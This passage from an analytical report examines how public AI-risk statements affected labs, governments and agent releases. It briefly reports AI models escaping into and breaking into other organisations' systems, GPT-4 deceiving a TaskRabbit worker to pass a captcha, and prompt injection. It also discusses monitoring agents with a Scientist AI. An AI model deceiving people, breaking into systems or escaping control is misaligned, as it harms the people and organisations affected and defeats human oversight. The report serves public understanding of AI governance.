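On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the CAIS statement, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike. Its job was to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had already secured on the problem over those four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

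OpenAI's commitment of computing power is the best candidate for a real effect of the statement, because computing power is what a lab needs most and OpenAI could have used it to build products. OpenAI's stated reason also resembles the CAIS statement, since it warned that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction". It said that its existing methods relied on people supervising the AI and would stop working once the AI was much smarter than its supervisors.

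But OpenAI did not mention the statement, and its leaders already held these views. In the week before CAIS published it, Altman and two other OpenAI executives had proposed an international body for AI safety, like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Sutskever and Leike both signed the statement and then led the team, probably because of the same worry. The statement may have helped them argue for the resources, but there is no public evidence that it did.

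Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn anonymously that it never got the computing power OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). They said that the team received far less than 20% through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. They also said that Murati, who had signed the CAIS statement, was among those involved in the refusals. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

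The pledge was also vague. One source said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on schedule. The pledge also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount promised would become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips.

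Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the problem had existed from the start. In either case, the team was short of computing power despite OpenAI's public promise and the signatures of its most senior people.

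### The summit in Britain

The British government provides the clearest documented link to the statement. On 26 October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London about the benefits and dangers of AI (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He quoted the CAIS sentence and announced a national AI safety institute, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023). On 1 and 2 November, he hosted the first AI Safety Summit for governments and technology companies.

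By the standards set out above, a quotation from a head of government is good evidence. CAIS had wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks, and a prime minister was now discussing them in a major speech. But the quotation doesn't show that Sunak would have acted differently without the statement. His government had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April, a month before the statement, and that taskforce became the institute.

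The summit's effect on the labs was also modest. Several of them agreed to let governments test their new models before release, but the agreement was voluntary. Sunak did not want to go much further. NDTV's *Rishi Sunak Says AI "Could Make It Easier To Build Chemical Weapons"* (2023) reported that he warned against rushing to regulate AI in the same speech. The sentence he quoted did not call for restrictions on the companies building AI, so he could accept that AI might cause extinction and still decline to impose any.

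### The safety frameworks, and the end of a pledge to pause

Safety frameworks are the company action the statement may have influenced that bears most directly on training and release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

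Anthropic's first version went furthest, because the company pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The pause letter had asked every lab to stop immediately for a fixed time, whereas Anthropic promised to stop alone if that condition arose. This filled the gap Ee and O'Brien had found in the White House commitments, because test results would now determine what the company did.

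All three companies said their frameworks were meant to manage severe risks from future models, which is close to the concern in the CAIS statement. But the frameworks had more immediate causes. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the outside team that had tested Claude 2, with helping it develop its policy. Before the November summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before a second summit, in Seoul, where companies promised governments that they would have one. Government requests for a specific document by a specific date explain the frameworks much more convincingly than the earlier one-sentence statement does.

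The companies could also rewrite frameworks that became inconvenient. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a bigger change in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

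Pichai had given the same reason for not pausing in March 2023. Anthropic's leaders had signed the CAIS statement and written the most demanding framework of the three, but within two and a half years they had reached a similar position. Competition makes it hard for any lab to stop alone, but a promise that holds only while a company is comfortably ahead is least useful in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some training later in 2026, after security incidents involving their own models.

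### Was it marketing?

Many critics thought the executives had signed for commercial reasons. Some argued that warnings of extinction work as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful enough to be worth buying. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cites the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that such talk served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. An essay in Undark argues that AI scientists also benefit if the public thinks their work is enormously important. It predicts that "mitigating" extinction would in practice mean vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs.

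The other version is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and had a say when governments wrote the laws. Altman had also backed a government licence for makers of the most powerful models. A rich company can easily afford to get a licence, but a start-up may not be able to.

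A critic quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) argued that the CAIS statement suited OpenAI better than a pause, which would have kept the company from extending its lead. The statement directed attention to policymakers and future risks, and OpenAI could keep selling all its existing products.

OpenAI's response to the European Union's AI Act is the best evidence for this suspicion. In May 2023, while the Act was still going through the legislature, Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe because he thought the proposals went too far. He partly took this back within days. In June, *Time* revealed that OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials in 2022, arguing that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. If the EU had treated such models as high-risk, OpenAI would have faced much stricter legal duties. The company thus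 supported regulation in general while resisting the most concrete law then proposed. Its objections may have been sincere, but a company that wanted to look responsible while giving up little would behave the same way.

The usual reply is that most signatories were academics with no AI product to sell, which is a good answer to the claim that the whole statement was a marketing exercise. The list includes many university professors, among them philosophers, physicists and specialists in pandemics, and Hinton had just left Google. It is hard to see how a philosopher would profit from a licensing scheme for AI models. A few of the academics, however, had ties to the labs. Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse, for example, are listed with both a university and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan with both Princeton and Google DeepMind.

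The reply does not clear the executives, because a professor's sincerity is not evidence of Altman's. Their motives may also have been mixed, since someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and also see that saying so helps their business. Later events only partly support the charge of regulatory capture. The White House commitments bound only the companies that made them and covered only models beyond the existing frontier, so they put no burden on smaller rivals, but they also put little on the leading labs.

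## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, two and a half years after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a more drastic demand. Its 30-word statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project.

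Both conditions must hold, so the ban would remain if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people still did not want it. The ban would cover development as well as release, so a lab could not build such a system even for its own use. FLI did not say who would decide whether scientists agree or how to measure public support.

FLI's statement and its press release define superintelligence differently. The statement's preamble describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), omits "significantly" and requires only "most" cognitive tasks. A model that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but could not run a company might meet only the press release's definition.

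FLI's website now dates the press release 27 March 2026, but the text announces a launch "today", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that launch on 22 October 2025. FLI probably changed the date by accident when it republished the page.

### Who signed and who did not

TIME counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 1,000 the same morning. The total had passed 15,000 by that evening, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Later counts were 32,214 in the essay *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* and more than 50,000 from the Center for AI Safety.

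FLI's own pages give two totals, an earlier one of 134,015 and a later one of 71,390, so new signatures can't explain the difference. The earlier total may include names that FLI had not checked, as seems to have happened with the pause letter.

The signatories were politically far more varied than in May 2023. They included President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed, as did evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers hoped to reach Trump's supporters while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

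Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both this call and the May 2023 statement. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed only the 2023 statement, which required them only to agree that AI might cause extinction. Signing the 2025 call would have meant asking governments to forbid something that OpenAI, at least, openly said it was trying to build.

TIME found one current OpenAI employee among the first signatories: Leo Gao, a member of its technical staff. Nine months later, about 350 people at OpenAI signed the employees' statement on pacing AI, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026). That statement asked only for the means to slow down, and senior executives supported it, which must have made it much easier for staff to sign.

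### The poll

FLI released a survey with the statement to show that public buy-in was missing. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). It weighted the answers to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Three of the results appeared in most of the coverage. As the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) explains them:

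- 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until they can prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it
- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation
- 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible"

The 64% combines about 30% of respondents who wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI with about 34% who would allow it once it was safe. TIME and Nolan described the whole 64% as holding the second view, so they understated how many people rejected the technology outright.

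Max Tegmark, FLI's president, overstated public opposition when he said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He was apparently counting everyone who had not chosen "as quickly as possible". But 16% of respondents accepted development either at that speed or through normal business processes, and Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous. A fairer comparison is 64% to 16%, which is still four to one.

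The margin of error covers only chance in who was sampled, not the effect of the wording, which mattered a lot here because few people have a settled opinion on superhuman AI. Respondents first read a description of it that included many researchers' belief that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Some answers were still inconsistent. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the most popular option, so some must have backed both.

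A poll released by a campaigning organisation is weak evidence for an exact percentage but better evidence of the general direction of opinion, particularly when the pollster publishes the descriptions and other surveys agree. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports a similar result from 1,118 voters, though the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which also has an interest in the subject, commissioned that survey. Quinnipiac University, which had no statement to promote, found in April 2025 that 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, a much milder position than support for a ban. FLI's headline results also do not show whether people would give up anything for a prohibition or change their vote over it.

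### What the companies did next

No frontier lab appears to have answered the statement in public. The launch-day reports by TIME and Nolan included no company response. Altman had at least disputed the pause letter in 2023, but that letter named a model and a number of months, so journalists could ask him about specifics. The superintelligence statement had no date or threshold, so a lab could safely ignore it.

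On 6 November, fifteen days after the launch, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that Mustafa Suleyman would lead it. Suleyman had signed the extinction statement in 2023, when he ran Inflection. He promised "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. This definition doesn't limit how capable the system could be, so Microsoft could meet it and still break FLI's proposed ban.

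The timing was almost certainly a coincidence. Microsoft's earlier deal with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and had capped the computation it could use to train a model. New terms removed those limits. The old contract had kept Microsoft below a compute threshold, which the pause letter could not do. OpenAI had leverage that FLI lacked, because Microsoft wanted OpenAI's models.

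Meta had renamed its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and kept the name. In November 2026 the division's head, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. He urged the whole industry to depart from its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so.

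OpenAI did not change its goal either. Altman called it a "superintelligence research company", and in September 2025 he said that superintelligence could arrive within five years, as Space Daily reports. By July 2026 he said that the industry might have to pace its progress. But The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* connects this to the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. Altman, who said he had felt the escape "very viscerally", did not credit a letter.

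### Objections to the statement

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued mainly that signers would dislike what it meant in practice. He thought a global body would need almost unchecked power to stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that such a body might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

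The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements as a first step, in which people establish that they share a goal before they make specific plans. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which reformers could rightly oppose before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He has a point, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence.

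Ball worried most about the clause that would end the ban once superintelligence is safe, because he could not see how the research needed to make it safe would continue during the ban. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised and guessed that FLI had added the clause to win over people like Ball.

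Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. Most countries similarly forbid the sale of a new medicine until its maker has shown that it is safe. His description is reasonable for the first condition but not for the second, which would in effect let the public block a lab that had met every safety standard.

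FLI did not say who would judge whether there was scientific consensus. This is a significant gap, but governments could fill it by appointing a panel like the one Bengio chairs for the *International AI Safety Report*. In FLI's poll, international scientific organisations were the most popular choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. A panel would still have to settle who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build the next ones, but a panel without them would lack knowledge it needed.

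### How a prohibition could work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, have tried to supply the missing details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cite FLI's statement as the demand their draft treaty would meet.

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs. The coalition would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models.

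The upper limit is about a twentieth of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, so the agreement would forbid anyone from repeating a training run that OpenAI had finished by early 2023. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because algorithms improve every year and get more capability out of the same computation. Because of these improvements, the draft also restricts some research into algorithms.

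To check compliance, the coalition would find the world's advanced AI chips and watch how their owners use them. Intelligence agencies would trace chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

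Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They still consider the alternative worse. They reject a halt by one country because, if only America paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

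Their draft partly answers Ball, because it relies on an agreement between states that inspect each other, which is far short of world government. But it also supports his prediction that the details would be unpleasant to sign. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* defends FLI's sentence by arguing that a sensible ban would barely affect AI development for now if the sceptics are right that superintelligence is many years off. The draft treaty, however, would stop frontier training at once. Both texts support FLI's 30-word sentence, so a signature on FLI's site doesn't show which of the two policies the signer wants.

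### Should the heads of the labs sign?

The short essay *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei already agree with most of the statement. All three have said they would slow down if they could, or that they wish there were more time. They usually add that coordination will never happen, which the essay calls "an awfully convenient belief". If they signed, each would know the others were willing, and it would be harder for any of them to cite the others as the reason to keep going.

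A reply to the essay argues that a chief executive who calls for a prohibition but keeps building looks hypocritical, even if he sincerely wants a rule that binds everyone and sees no point in stopping alone. It suggests stating openly that any commitment applies only if the world coordinates. FLI could easily have added such a clause, which would have removed the executives' most respectable excuse for not signing.

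Another argument for a government ban over a private agreement is that companies can obey a statute without risking an antitrust violation. Amodei has warned that companies could breach antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to slow down, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports, and a lawsuit already accuses four labs of doing so.

However, the essay goes too far in finding "not much daylight" between the executives' remarks and the statement. Wanting superintelligence to arrive five years later does not mean agreeing that the public may forbid it altogether. Amodei's later support for *Pacing the Frontier*, which prohibits nothing, is consistent with wanting only a delay.

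### From the statement to Congress

FLI carried the demand into politics through organisations with members and lobbyists, including unions, which can put pressure on members of Congress in ways that famous signatories cannot. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, calls for a halt to the race to superintelligence under the same two conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It also demands off-switches for powerful systems and criminal penalties for some executives. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists endorsements from groups that rarely campaign together, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

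At least one member of Congress, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, signed FLI's statement in 2025, though in his accompanying comment he asked only that developers and policymakers consider the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill to 3 September, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered it as new on 23 September. The later date is more likely to be right.

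*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is harsher than FLI's statement because its ban is permanent. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill also defines superintelligence more broadly, as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. FLI meant AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. The bill's first test might cover models that companies already sell, depending on which humans a court used for comparison. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

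| Text | What it would prohibit | When the prohibition could end | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement | Developing superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Once superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly after decades | A coalition led by the United States and China |
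| Sanders and Casar's bill | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Never, though a separate pause on other advanced AI would end once new rules exist | A new federal department |

Two current lab employees publicly backed the bill: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. As far as is publicly known, neither company changed its plans because of it.

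FLI's influence on the bill is plausible but hard to isolate. Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation, and Bannon attended a conference on the issue with him that week. But Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. It also said the companies had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to do so.

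On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House's voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside assessments but prohibits nothing. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so companies could sign a document with that title without accepting any limit on superintelligence in FLI's sense.

Some of the best-known signatories of FLI's statement have since added a narrower demand. On 13 October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Outsiders could check whether a lab had met such a standard, but they cannot check compliance with a ban on a system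 nobody has built yet.

After Wang's post in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development should be Congress's top priority. Sanders asked the "new Democratic majority" to do both. Even if that majority passed Sanders's bill, Trump could veto it, and he had spent September resisting much milder rules.

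## What the three statements meant for autonomous agents

AI agents carried out the break-ins that Sanders's office cited in September 2026, but none of the three best-known statements contains a demand about agents. The statements might still have restrained agents indirectly. One way to check is to ask which agents would have existed even if every company had fully complied with each statement.

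### An agent without a training run

The pause letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not cover models already on the market, including GPT-4. AutoGPT is free software that turns GPT-4 into an agent. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the games and software company Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023, according to Belcic in *What is AutoGPT?*

By itself, a language model can only produce text. If the text contains useful instructions, some other program has to carry them out, as OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). AutoGPT is such a program. Suppose someone wants a list of the five cheapest hotels in Lisbon with parking. The project's manual, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, and the instructions to the model that Weng (2023) reprints show roughly what happens:

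1. The user installs AutoGPT, enters the key to a paid OpenAI account and types in the goal.
2. AutoGPT writes a prompt. It contains the goal, an instruction to decide everything without the user's help, and a list of 20 commands, such as searching Google, opening a web page, writing a file, running a Python program and sending a tweet.
3. AutoGPT sends the prompt to GPT-4, which returns some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, perhaps a Google search for "cheap Lisbon hotels parking".
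4. The user approves the command, approves several steps in advance, or quits.
5. Ordinary code runs the search.
6. AutoGPT puts the results into a new prompt and sends that to GPT-4. The prompt has room for only about 4,000 words of recent history, so GPT-4 has to save important facts to files.
7. The loop repeats until GPT-4 returns the command "Task Complete".

Richards did not have to train a model to build AutoGPT. The hotel search does not change GPT-4's parameters, so it adds nothing to the computation that FLI wanted to limit. The agent's memory is text that AutoGPT stores and later pastes back into a prompt, which does not train the model either. AutoGPT also had a mode for people without access to GPT-4 that ran entirely on the older GPT-3.5, so the loop would still have worked, though less well, if a far harsher letter had got GPT-4 withdrawn.

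The gap did little harm in 2023 because the agents worked so poorly. Weng called AutoGPT a "cool proof-of-concept demo" with many reliability problems, and noted that language models struggled to adjust their plans after unexpected errors. Significant Gravitas warned users against the "continuous" mode, which ran without asking for their approval, because the agent might run forever or do things they would not have approved.

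FLI knew that people could misuse a finished model in this way. In its published answers to questions about the letter, it cited a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A pause in training would not have prevented such misuse. To prevent it, FLI would have had to ask OpenAI to restrict what customers did with GPT-4, for instance by closing accounts that ran it in an unsupervised loop. OpenAI was well placed to do this, since AutoGPT had to call one of its models at every step.

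A much longer pause might have held agents back indirectly, because an agent makes fewer mistakes when it runs on a better model. But under a limit on computation, labs could have kept refining models of GPT-4's size for work as agents. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives an idea of what refinement might achieve, reporting that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46% on a tool-use test in an airline setting, up from 36% for its predecessor, at the same price and speed. The model had therefore probably not grown much, although Anthropic did not disclose how it made the improvement.

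### Tools and autonomous machines

The May 2023 statement on extinction restricts nothing, so it would not have restrained any agent. FLI's October 2025 statement would prohibit an agent only if it were a superintelligence, and nobody claims that any agent released so far is one. The ban would have allowed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

Several signatories wanted a different limit from the one they signed. In the press release by Hardin, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore supports powerful AI tools but opposes "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari likewise asks for "controllable AI tools" that help people today. The sentence they signed does not mention autonomy. It would forbid a system that knew more than every scientist alive but could only answer questions, yet allow a company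 to give an agent with the skills of a mediocre programmer full control of a hospital's computers.

FLI may have had good reason to leave autonomy out, since Moore objected only to autonomy combined with superhuman ability. A ban on autonomy alone would also be easy to get around, because someone can turn a question-answering system into an agent by putting it in a loop like Richards's.

### Agents kept arriving

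| Date | Event | What it meant for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT plugins | ChatGPT can fetch web pages, run code and use other companies' services |
| 29 March 2023 | FLI publishes the pause letter | No limit on agents that use GPT-4 or weaker models |
| 30 March 2023 | Richards releases AutoGPT | Anyone with a paid OpenAI account can run a model in a loop |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | No limit |
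| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI announces the Assistants API | Developers can build assistants into their own products |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic releases computer use | Claude can read a screen, move a cursor, click and type |
| January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator | An agent can use a web browser for a customer |
| July 2025 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent | One agent has both a browser and a terminal, on a virtual computer |
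| 22 October 2025 | FLI publishes the superintelligence statement | No limit below superintelligence |
| Early 2026 | OpenClaw, an open-source agent, becomes popular | People can run a general-purpose agent on their own computers |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI delays the full rollout of GPT-5.6 | US officials hold back a frontier model |

Even the timing gives little reason to suspect that the statements had an effect. OpenAI announced plugins six days before the pause letter became public. It announced the Assistants API in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), five or six weeks after a six-month pause would have ended. Gülen (2023) took the quoted phrase in the title *OpenAI Assistants API will let devs create "agent-like experiences"* from the launch, so by then OpenAI was openly selling components for building agents. A few months after FLI's superintelligence statement,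 OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for agents, arguably drew more attention and concern to agents than ever before, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

### Launches that companies narrowed

Some companies did release agents slowly or with features missing. OpenAI gave plugins to a small group of users first, because its testers had found that without safeguards plugins could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and perform prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in text it reads, such as a web page. OpenAI also limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages, so the plugin could not submit forms, and cut off its code-running plugin from the internet. OpenAI chose these restrictions before the pause letter was public.

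Plugins then did badly for a commercial reason. In June 2023 Willison noted that Altman had reportedly said plugins had not found a market, and Willison himself used only OpenAI's browser and code interpreter. Someone who knew only that plugins had failed within months of the pause letter could easily have thought the letter was the cause.

Anthropic also restricted computer use, limiting Claude's ability to use social media, create accounts and interact with government websites, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils AI Assistant That Can Navigate Computer Screens*. Anthropic called the feature experimental and advised developers to start with low-risk tasks. Claude completed only 14.9% of the tasks in a standard test of computer use, or 22% when it could take more steps.

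Anthropic also had a safety argument for releasing computer use early. Its models then needed only modest safeguards under its own safety framework, and it thought it was better to deal with the problems of computer use at that stage than to introduce the skill in a far more dangerous model. Anthropic believed it needed experience with a weak system to know what the safety rules should be. FLI had argued almost the opposite in 2023, that labs should write the rules before they built more powerful systems.

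Anthropic was right that people learn a lot about a product's failures by using it. But customers also come to rely on the product, which makes it harder to withdraw when a more dangerous model arrives. Despite the early start, the labs had not learned enough to contain their agents by the time of the 2026 break-ins, less than two years later, although a later start might have gone worse.

According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI required ChatGPT agent to get the user's approval for sensitive steps such as payments, and limited its terminal's network access. Government officials delayed GPT-5.6, which is the clearest case of outsiders holding back a launch. No public explanation given for these decisions mentioned an open letter.

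### Researchers who did take a stand on agents

The nearest thing to a statement against agents is a four-author paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents would attack 17 months later. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, had been one of the sharpest critics of the pause letter. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* took the same position in July 2025.

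Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, a person's code prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model decides which branch of the program to follow, which tool to use, and whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints", and argue that nobody should build one because it could override human control. They accept semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

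Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risk grows as people hand over control. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 20-step task correctly only about 36% of the time. A person who checks the work halfway can catch many of the failures. Mitchell and colleagues admit that more autonomous agents can be more helpful because they need less guidance, but consider the risks to people's safety too great at the highest level of autonomy.

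Their line is hard to apply, however. AutoGPT could write a Python program and run it, so it belongs at the top of the scale, although by default a user had to approve every command. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are also built to write and run code. Both were on the market at the end of 2025, and the companies would have had to withdraw them if they had taken the scale literally. If "beyond predefined constraints" is the real test, a company could pass by setting very loose constraints.

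Yoshua Bengio, who signed all three of the best-known statements, has proposed an alternative to AI agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. To keep a forecast from influencing what it predicts, users could ask about an imaginary world in which the Scientist AI does not exist.

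Companies could also use the Scientist AI to supervise ordinary agents. If an agent proposed deleting a folder of old customer records, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of a harm such as losing data the company must keep by law. If the company accepted a risk of up to 1% and the estimate was 4%, the system would block the deletion. This would be more useful than asking a tired employee to approve every step, if the estimates were accurate and the company did not raise its limit whenever the blocks became inconvenient.

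The proposal has two obvious weaknesses. It was a research plan, not a working product, and AutoGPT shows how easily people can turn a system that only answers questions into one that acts. Bengio and colleagues anticipate the second problem and want to rule out persistent loops inside and outside the model, but whoever runs the system would have to respect that rule. They also suggest using a Scientist AI to help build superintelligence more safely, so their plan is more an alternative route for AI development than a halt to it.

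The two papers have four and 13 authors, far fewer than the tens of thousands of people who signed FLI's letters, but papers do not collect signatures, and many more researchers may agree with them. No frontier lab appears to have publicly adopted either proposal, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent five months after both papers came out. Many products do ask for a user's approval before risky steps, as Mitchell and colleagues would want. That idea did not come from their paper, since AutoGPT already asked for approval in 2023, when OpenAI was also restricting plugins.

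### What developers disclose about agent safety

Researchers have also tried to find out how developers test the agents they sell. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled the first public database of such agents and found limited information on safety. In the second edition, Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents in more depth, as of 31 December 2025. Using only public information and corrections from the companies, they recorded 45 facts about each agent, eight of them about safety, evaluation and social impact.

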